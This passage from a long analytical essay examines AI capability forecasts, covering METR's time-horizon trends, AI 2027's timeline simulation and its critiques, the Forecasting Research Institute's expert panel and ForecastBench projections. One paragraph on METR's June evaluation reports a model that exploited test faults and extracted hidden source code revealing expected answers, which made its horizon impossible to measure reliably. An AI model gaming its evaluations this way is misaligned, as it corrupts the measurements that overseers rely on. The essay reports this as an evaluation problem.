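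For February 2026, the exponential implied a time horizon of 3.2 hours and the sigmoid at most about 3.4, so choosing the right shape would have made almost no difference to the forecast. Both figures were far too low because horizons had grown much faster than either curve implied.

The 89-day rate looks much better, but METR published it only a week before Opus 4.6 came out and had fitted it to AI models released since 2024. Those included Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 320 minutes, so the data already covered about two-thirds of the growth from 60 minutes to 12 hours, measured in doublings.

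A fairer test of the 89-day rate starts from Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes and came out 73 days before Opus 4.6. Over those 73 days, the horizon would grow to 9.4 hours if it doubled every 89 days, or to 6.8 hours if it doubled every 207 days. Both forecasts are inside Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours, so its result provides almost no new evidence for choosing between them.

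The change of suite could also explain part of the error in the forecast from the 207-day rate, since METR had estimated that rate on the original tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose 56% with the change, and dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by 1.56 gives 7.7 hours, still more than twice the forecast. The same adjustment lowers the bottom of the interval to 3.2 hours, so the Opus 4.6 result is evidence against the slower rate but doesn't quite rule it out.

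Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, is stronger evidence. By the end of March 2026, 400 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 207 days would have given a horizon of 3.8 hours, and doubling every 89 days would have given 22.5 hours. Reaching at least 16 hours by then required an average doubling time of 100 days or less. That is consistent with the 89-day rate, but a lower bound can't show whether 22.5 hours was right.

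### Predicting tasks and predicting AI models

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. They used cross-validation, hiding about a fifth of the families at a time and predicting how often each AI model would succeed on the hidden tasks. This differs from forecasting progress, though readers could easily confuse the two.

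Like Zhu's test on hidden benchmarks, the method starts from each AI model's results on other tasks. A forecaster has no results for next year's models, so she must estimate their ability, α, from a trend or a theory. Nguyen and Fithian use release dates only to draw their charts, and say they do not challenge the exponential growth METR observed.

METR's regression assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve that all the AI models share. They compared two versions of this approach with a variant of METR's method, using the Brier score, the logarithmic score and scores aimed at the 50% and 80% horizons, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both versions had better average scores than the METR variant on all 12 measures.

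The flexible curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range, tasks that take humans longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This complicates the dispute over curve shapes, because the horizon can rise rapidly without an equally rapid rise in ability.

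METR's published trend may be less vulnerable to this problem than it first appears. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also estimates each AI model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. Once rescaled, these estimates match METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own method do. METR's straight-line assumption seems to smooth over the flat stretch, so its chart may track ability well even where the labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

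The improvement in scores came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest AI models, the old and new methods give nearly the same success curves. The reanalysis therefore does little to narrow the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, which matter most for deciding between the growth curves.

### Too few long tasks

METR can locate an AI model's horizon only if the suite has enough tasks that the model usually solves and enough that it usually fails. By early 2026, the strongest AI models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the expanded suite nearly saturated. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

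If METR judged an AI model on those five tasks alone, solving three instead of two would raise its success rate from 40% to 60%. With the slope calculated above for Opus 4.5, that would multiply the estimated horizon by four. The actual regression uses all 228 tasks, which makes the estimate steadier, but an AI model's success on five-minute tasks does little to show whether its horizon is 12 hours or 40.

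Running the same long tasks more often adds less information than one might expect, because an AI model's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. If the attempts were independent, a model would always solve or always fail the task in about 60% of cases in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83% of cases. METR needs more long tasks to narrow the intervals substantially.

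Choices in the analysis also affect horizon estimates more near the top of the suite. In March 2026 METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The January figures above, including the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, predate the correction. Even if that starting point were 20% lower, both forecasts from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would remain inside the interval.

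Cheating caused a much larger problem in June. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public AI model it had evaluated with its standard program. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts such attempts. Even with a doubling time of 89 days, that gap equals more than a year of growth, and METR does not consider either figure reliable.

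A measured horizon of at least 16 hours is enough to reject a ceiling of 3.4 hours, and probably one of 5.4 hours. But AI models with true horizons of 20 hours and 100 hours could both be above the range that METR's suite of 228 tasks measures well. If horizons had levelled off after Mythos Preview at 20 hours, the suite would have been poorly suited to detecting it.

One way around the problem is to require a higher success rate. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite still has plenty of room at 80% success, where horizons are much shorter. In spring 2025, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record at 80%, with horizons of 20 minutes. Naam puts Mythos Preview at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, the 80% horizon doubled about every 97 days, close to the pace at 50%. This calculation uses only two AI models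 and mixes the original suite with the revised one, but it suggests that running out of long tasks does not fully explain the faster growth.

The human times are another source of doubt. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using contrived tasks and for timing a small, biased sample of people. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical engineers on every task, every horizon would be double its true length, but the doubling time would be unchanged. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. Suppose the testers took twice as long as typical engineers on tasks timed at one hour and four times as long on tasks timed at 16 hours. A measured rise from 1 hour to 16 would then be a true rise from half an hour to 4 hours. That is three doublings instead of four, so the true doubling time would be a third longer than the measured one.

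### METR's work since September 2026

METR's recent evaluations have tested more directly whether AI can speed up AI research. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of how well it judges conceptual arguments.

In November METR reported on a review of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research, but with much uncertainty. Neither curve predicts an acceleration, although the index doesn't measure time horizons. METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that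 growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found some abilities still improving exponentially. The summary gives no new horizons or doubling times, so it doesn't show which of the earlier rates was closest.

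Progress was less clear on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks like these, where success is hard to verify.

Results from inside AI companies raise a similar doubt. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work. After adjusting OpenAI's data for unclear or impossible requests, he puts the 80% horizon on that work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated one. Four months at one company is a short record, but horizons could grow exponentially on METR's tasks and more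 slowly in everyday research.

Longer tasks should let METR measure horizons too long for its 228-task suite, but they also change the scale again. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the roughly straight relationship between human time and difficulty may not hold beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest task in that suite. If much longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons could rise sharply after a small gain in ability. If they are much more difficult, the curve could flatten while ability keeps rising at the same rate.

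## AI 2027 and the grading of its forecasts

Unlike METR's trend line, AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives reasons why horizons should grow faster or slower in future. In the scenario, a fictional company automates its coding early in 2027, then reaches superintelligence within the year by using AI systems that do AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the simulation behind the date for automated coding.

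AI 2027 forecasts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task in AI research about 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies of the system for every human engineer.

### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and estimates when horizons will be long enough for a superhuman coder. They put the doubling time at 4.5 months, between METR's estimates of seven months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland thought METR's tasks were so much easier than real work that an AI system would need a horizon of ten working years on them to qualify as a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate was one and a half months.

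Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

constant: nT

accelerating: 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten working years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
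| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |

On the accelerating path, all the doublings together can never take more than 10T, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028. The starting horizon therefore has little effect on the forecast date. If the horizon in March 2025 had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, that would delay the ten-year horizon by less than four months. Lifland replies that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also think acceleration less likely.

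The simulation then adds feedback from AI-assisted research. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. Since he and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, overall progress would be nearly five times as fast. The speed-up grows gradually as AI systems approach the level of a superhuman coder. Lifland's median from this method was August 2027, earlier than either of his dates in the table, so the feedback must have a large effect.

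### From a benchmark to real work

The second method first forecasts when AI agents will score 1.5 on five of the seven RE-Bench problems, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours. A logistic curve fitted to past record scores reaches this level in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then estimate how long AI systems will need to acquire the abilities the benchmark leaves out, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic scoring. They measure each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

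| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Professional forecasters from FutureSearch used the same framework. Their median estimates for the gaps add up to 75 months, compared with 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. The method gave a median arrival date of 2032 for the FutureSearch forecasters, 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Most of the difference comes from gaps with little data. Jurkovic called his figure for working without feedback mostly an intuitive guess.

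*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that such forecasts have a poor record because people discover new gaps once AI systems have crossed the old ones. It also includes the reply that, with earlier benchmarks, it was more obvious that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding. The allowance for "anything overlooked" is meant to cover such undiscovered gaps, but past data can't show how large it should be.

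### Which parts are causal

Much of the simulation is descriptive extrapolation, including the current doubling time, the RE-Bench curve and the falling cost of running AI models. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project concedes that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

AI 2027 uses the causal claims to explain why progress will depart from those lines. One is that skills learned on long tasks carry over to still longer ones, so going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is easier than going from one hour to two. Another is that AI assistance speeds up research, which produces better assistance. The simulation also includes causes of slower progress. It halves the growth of computing power from 2029 and slows the human contribution to research from about 2028, unless a superhuman coder has arrived by then.

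The resulting dates ranged widely. After allowing for factors outside the simulation, Lifland gave a median of 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland also describes a trade-off between plausibility and detail, since a vaguer story is more likely to come true.

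### titotal's critique and the replies

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025) is the best-known attack on the simulation. Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, argued that the case for accelerating doublings was conceptually flawed, that the simulation left out important variables, and that the second method was worse than the simpler one. A published graph of the forecast also did not match the simulation's output.

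Lifland had already revised the simulation in May, crediting suggestions from Peter Johnson. The revision moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 by the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 by the second. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the first method's forecast and 8 to the second's. The probability of accelerating doublings now started lower and rose as horizons lengthened. titotal thought most of the objections still applied after these changes.

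The AI 2027 authors apologised for the graph, which was not typical of simulated paths leading to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They dropped an argument for acceleration based on companies releasing new AI models sooner after training them. They agreed that it might be better to leave out RE-Bench, because its forecast was inconsistent with the one for time horizons. They admitted that the ceiling on the RE-Bench curve was a guess, but preferred a guess to no curve. They still considered the simulation the least bad one available.

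In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a coding error. In their example, AI assistance should have made algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code gave 3.06. Correcting the error moved the median forecast about nine months later. The error was in the part of the simulation behind the forecast's most distinctive claim, and comparing the forecast with benchmark scores would probably not have revealed it.

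### Running the curve backwards

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to different views of how closely calculations and graphs should match past data, and considers titotal too strict in several places. As a rough check, the table uses the published central values to extend each path backward from a 15-minute horizon in February 2025, leaving out the research feedback, and compares it with METR's long-run doubling time of 7.5 months for 80% horizons.

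| Path | Lifland's probability | Implied horizon, February 2022 | Implied horizon, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend | – | 32 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Accelerating | 45% | 19 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Constant | 45% | 3.5 seconds | 0.014 seconds |
| Slowing | 10% | 0.007 seconds | none |

The accelerating path comes reasonably close to the past trend, but this is weak support for it. Lifland and Jurkovic had already seen that doublings were faster recently than over the long run, and cited this as a reason to expect acceleration. They don't derive the 10% rate from the data. Many other curves with shrinking doubling times would pass near the same points but reach ten years at different dates.

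The other two paths fit the earlier data badly. The slowing path implies that the horizon was zero 45 months before February 2025, although METR had measured AI models older than that. The paths could reasonably be defended as meant only to run forwards, from a new and faster trend that began around 2024, but they would then depend on about a year of data and lose the support of the six-year record.

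A model's failure to reproduce past data counts against it only if the cause it proposes should already have been at work. If long tasks have always become easier relative to short ones, the old data should show it, but data on tasks of seconds and minutes can't test an effect that begins at horizons of days or weeks. Lifland's revision in May moved the simulation towards an effect that begins at these longer horizons, which made the assumption more plausible but harder to check against existing results.

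titotal's standard was that a model needs strong conceptual justification or validation against existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique, and its author had independently set the chance of acceleration to about zero when trying out the code. The simulation can still be useful for finding out which assumptions matter. That use doesn't require its dates to be right.

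### How the authors calculate pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared 15 numerical predictions with events up to the end of 2025. The predictions covered benchmarks, time horizons, company revenue and value, computing power, and "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace for each prediction, where 1 means the world is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

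One example is the valuation of the leading AI company. The scenario starts at the beginning of April 2025, and the company reaches $500 billion in June, between two and three months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, between six and seven months after the scenario's start.

pace = time taken in the scenario / time taken in reality

This gives between 0.29 and 0.50, depending on the exact days; the authors' figure was 0.44. AI 2027 predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. If the predicted rise was a straight line, scores rose 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, a pace of 0.19. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

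Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, which the authors summarised as roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the category average, although it was less flattering, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less central.

A pace can also be turned into a new date:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

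At 0.65 times the forecast pace, full coding automation moves from the start of 2027 to the end of that year, and superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the authors put the two events in mid-2028 and mid-2030.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026. It puts progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the metrics and the averaging method, and uses 75% as its central figure. By the formula, a 75% pace puts coding automation in mid-2027, and the full range of paces puts it between about March and October 2027.

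Some of the increase may come from new grading rules. These drop the predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. They also require separate grades for uplift from public and internal AI systems. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but a forecaster's record should include them.

### Why pace is not a score

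Pace doesn't take account of probabilities, as a proper score would. Someone who gave the scenario a 60% chance of being roughly right and someone who gave it 5% would both get a pace of 65%, although the first made a much bolder claim. Once a superhuman coder arrives, forecasters could compute a CRPS for Lifland's registered distribution over its arrival date, but not for the scenario alone.

Averaging ratios can mislead too. If one quantity moves at half the predicted speed and another at double, the mean pace is 1.25, which makes the world look ahead of the scenario overall. Pace also depends heavily on the starting value. If the scenario predicts that uplift will rise from 1.2 to 1.3 and it actually rises from 1.1 to 1.2, the increase is as predicted but the pace is zero, because uplift has only reached the scenario's starting value.

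After AI 2027 came out, METR reported a trial in which experienced developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, and its estimate for the end of 2025 was similar to what AI 2027 had assumed for the start of the story. It graded progress on this measure at only 17% of the forecast pace. In replies to readers, it called the grade arguably too harsh, since uplift had risen during the year.

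The grading also does not include a baseline forecast. The revenue prediction was good, but extrapolating from OpenAI's growth up to August 2024 gives about the same $18 billion.

### Problems with self-grading

The authors judged their own predictions, though they published the spreadsheet and reported several failures. Self-grading matters most for uplift, which nobody can observe directly, so the authors had to estimate the outcome as well as the forecast. Their evidence ranged from the slowdown METR found to a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding.

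For time horizons, the grade depended on which curve counted as the forecast. METR's results were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 simulation, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous graph. The simulation better reflects what the forecasters believed, but the public saw the graph, and the forecasters chose the central path only from runs that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027.

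The verbal predictions were harder to grade. The authors judged most of them to be on pace, including the prediction of AI agents that impressed in demonstrations but were unreliable in practice. They marked down the prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, because they estimated the lead at two months at most. One reader pointed out that the scenario's company withheld its best system from the public for months, while in reality the public seemed to be getting new coding agents within about a month. One author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

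The mid-2026 chapters contained clearer misses. As far as the authors knew, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The chapters' largest numerical error was on a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI. In a comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author said they perhaps should have left this measure out, because public awareness doesn't affect the pace of AI progress. Leaving it out would have raised the estimated pace. The argument is sound for forecasting capabilities, but the author made it after the prediction had failed.

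### Predictions that could separate the model from a trend

Events in 2025 could hardly test the causal claims. Jurkovic expected progress in algorithms to be only 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 by the time AI agents mastered RE-Bench, and Lifland roughly agreed. If algorithms account for half of progress, overall progress would be 3% to 30% faster, and noise in benchmark scores could easily hide a difference of that size.

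The forecasts for the end of 2026 are more demanding. A central path at the scenario's speed reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours at the end of March. If horizons kept doubling every 97 days, as they had over the previous year, the record at the end of December would be about 29 hours, about a quarter of the scenario's figure. Reaching 120 hours would require a doubling every eight weeks.

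The prediction also depends on the version of the model. In a newer simulation by the same authors, a path adjusted to match the scenario's speed reaches a horizon of about a year by the same date, roughly 17 times the earlier prediction in working hours. A measured horizon of 120 hours would match the earlier version and contradict the newer one. The scenario puts uplift at 1.9 by the end of 2026, but forecasters would need to agree on how to measure uplift before scoring that prediction.

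### The forecasts during 2026

The authors' dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. By then they were forecasting an "automated coder", a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

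One reason Kokotajlo and Lifland gave was that METR's revised suite and its results for newer AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, showed faster growth than before. Both had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. They also cited the rapid adoption of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

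Kokotajlo made another change that was more a matter of judgement. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. No measurement of an AI model's horizon can show what horizon is required, so a forecaster can adjust this number up or down after a surprising result.

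The August update reduced the dependence on time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate the date, one from revenue and one from coding uplift. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. For (uplift − 1) to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. If present uplift were 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in a later study, the date would be spring 2029. METR thought its figures were probably too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

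All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift figures.

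Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree, and Lifland suspects that the biggest difference outside the model's parameters is intuition. According to AI Futures Project, when they extrapolate from coding agents, Kokotajlo feels that automation will come in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer. Lifland also sets his forecast later than the simulation's to allow for unknown mistakes. He did the same in April 2025, choosing 2030 when the simulation's second method gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

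Since August, all the group's dates have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group had not made this clear, and only some of its members had assumed it. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, a late arrival will not count against the new forecasts, so anyone scoring them will have to judge how much of the delay was deliberate.

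## The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and its ForecastBench projection

The Forecasting Research Institute puts its questions to several hundred people and sets the resolution rules in advance, whereas AI 2027 was written by a handful of people, two of whom graded its predictions. One of the institute's questions concerned ForecastBench, its own test of how well AI models forecast events. The institute's researchers had already published a trend line for that benchmark, so there are both human forecasts and a trend projection for nearly the same milestone.

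### How the panel works

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe LEAP, a monthly survey that began in June 2025. Over the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 119 from policy organisations, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions for comparison.

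The institute invited people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff of leading AI companies. About 28% of those who accepted had ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on directing resources towards improving the world, compared with 14% of those invited. About 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for differences within a group, for example if laboratory employees who answer surveys think differently from colleagues who don't.

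Each question comes with resolution rules and background figures. For many numerical questions, respondents give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. The institute ties rewards to proper scoring rules, which most earlier surveys of AI experts did not do.

The first questions resolve at the end of 2025, and some run to 2040 or later. The institute should eventually be able to check whether people who are accurate in the short run hold particular views about the long run. It found no such link in its 2022 tournament, but that test used only 38 resolved questions.

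For some of the broadest questions, the panel will decide the outcome. One describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asks which one the average panelist will say matches the world by 2030. On average, experts gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that many respondents probably misread this long question and gave their own view of AI progress instead of predicting what the panel would say. The institute corrected its description of the question but maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings. It defended the format as a way to make the question possible to score.

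The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can distinguish changes in their opinions from changes in who responded. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the two groups fell by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more.

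### Two questions with early answers

In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the institute asked for forecasts of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. The model achieved this on problems from the third quarter of 2025, and scores may be lower on the new problems that the benchmark regularly adds. The institute nevertheless says that the question will resolve at 33% or more.

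According to a reader's comment on that post, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, whereas the previous leaders had solved one each. The median forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems, about three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. An AI model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score by any AI model, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The experts' forecast was far below the score that will decide the question, but 15 problems are too few to measure precisely how far they misjudged AI models' programming ability.

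The second question asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports. That was already above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left. (Naam had put the same AI model at 4 hours. With the lower figure, the 80% horizon has doubled about every 108 days since o3, instead of every 97.)

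To get from 1.5 hours on 20 April to the forecast 3.5 hours on 31 December, the record would have to double every 209 days, almost exactly METR's original estimate of 207 days. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies doubling every 216 days. Many panelists may have used the older, slower trend, although METR had published much shorter doubling times in January. Doubling every 131 days would have given 5.8 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every 89 days would have given about 11 hours.

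The panel also forecast when an AI model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If horizons grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 at the rate the experts' forecast implies, they would reach eight hours in about September 2027. The experts' later date suggests that many expected growth to slow or METR to have trouble measuring such long horizons.

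The programming score was far above the experts' median forecast for 2026, while the time horizon was still slightly below the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with months to go. Early results have the same bias as backtests that use only resolved questions, because a new record can show at any time that a forecast was too low, but nobody can tell that a forecast was too high until the deadline. A panelist who forecast a 12-hour horizon for 2026 may turn out to be much further off than the median. The institute said it looked forward to identifying the most accurate panelists, but it does not appear to have published formal scores by the start of December 2026.

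### How ForecastBench compares forecasters

ForecastBench covers events ranging from inflation to sports records, and few of its questions concern AI. Every two weeks, AI models receive 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions" (for example, whether an inflation rate will have risen by a given date), which software generates from regularly updated figures. The other half are "market questions" (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030), which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The overall score weights the two halves equally.

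The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which 39 superforecasters took part. Karger and colleagues found then that the superforecasters' median clearly beat the best AI model (p < 0.001). Later AI models have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty:

adjusted score = (p − y)² − difficulty of the question

For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. For a dataset question, it comes from a regression that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's general level, the question's difficulty and a random error. The institute then adds a constant so that the results look like ordinary Brier scores.

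This allows only indirect comparisons between forecasters who never answered the same question. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shares no questions with the superforecasters, so their relative positions depend on a chain of other AI models, some of which share questions with GPT-4.5 and some with the superforecasters. Any error in the links adds to the error in the comparison.

### A trend line that reaches the superforecasters

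*How well can large language models predict the future?*, published by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in October 2025, reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. It estimated that the best AI score was improving by 0.016 a year and, by extending that trend in a straight line, projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. On a podcast, Nate Silver had expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to reach this milestone and Tyler Cowen had expected one or two, so the projection was closer to Cowen's estimate.

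Dividing the gap by the rate gives 0.020 / 0.016 = 1.25 years, which ends in January 2027 if counted from October 2025 and in about May 2026 if counted from GPT-4.5's release. Neither date matches the projected November 2026, because the projection starts from the fitted line rather than from GPT-4.5's own score. A line that falls by 0.016 a year and reaches 0.081 in November 2026 must have been at about 0.109 when GPT-4.5 came out, so GPT-4.5 was about half a year ahead of the trend.

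The institute repeated the calculation in January 2026, after outside teams had begun to enter their own systems. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds put the gap at 0.017 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall | 95% interval, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected in October 2025 | June 2026 | March 2026 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
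| Projected in January 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| The institute's later claim of parity or better | May 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | |

In both projections, AI catches up later on the overall score than on either dataset questions or market questions, probably because different models led on the two types. In October, o3 was best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions. A single model that had caught up on both types would also have caught up on the overall score, which is their average.

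On market questions, GPT-4.5 largely copied the market price, which the institute had included in the prompt. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. AI models improved by 0.036 a year on market questions when the institute withheld prices and outside tools, compared with 0.015 a year when it provided them. A model that copies prices scores well from the start and has little room to improve, so the published trend on these questions partly measured how accurate the markets were.

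### The panel's dates for beating the benchmark

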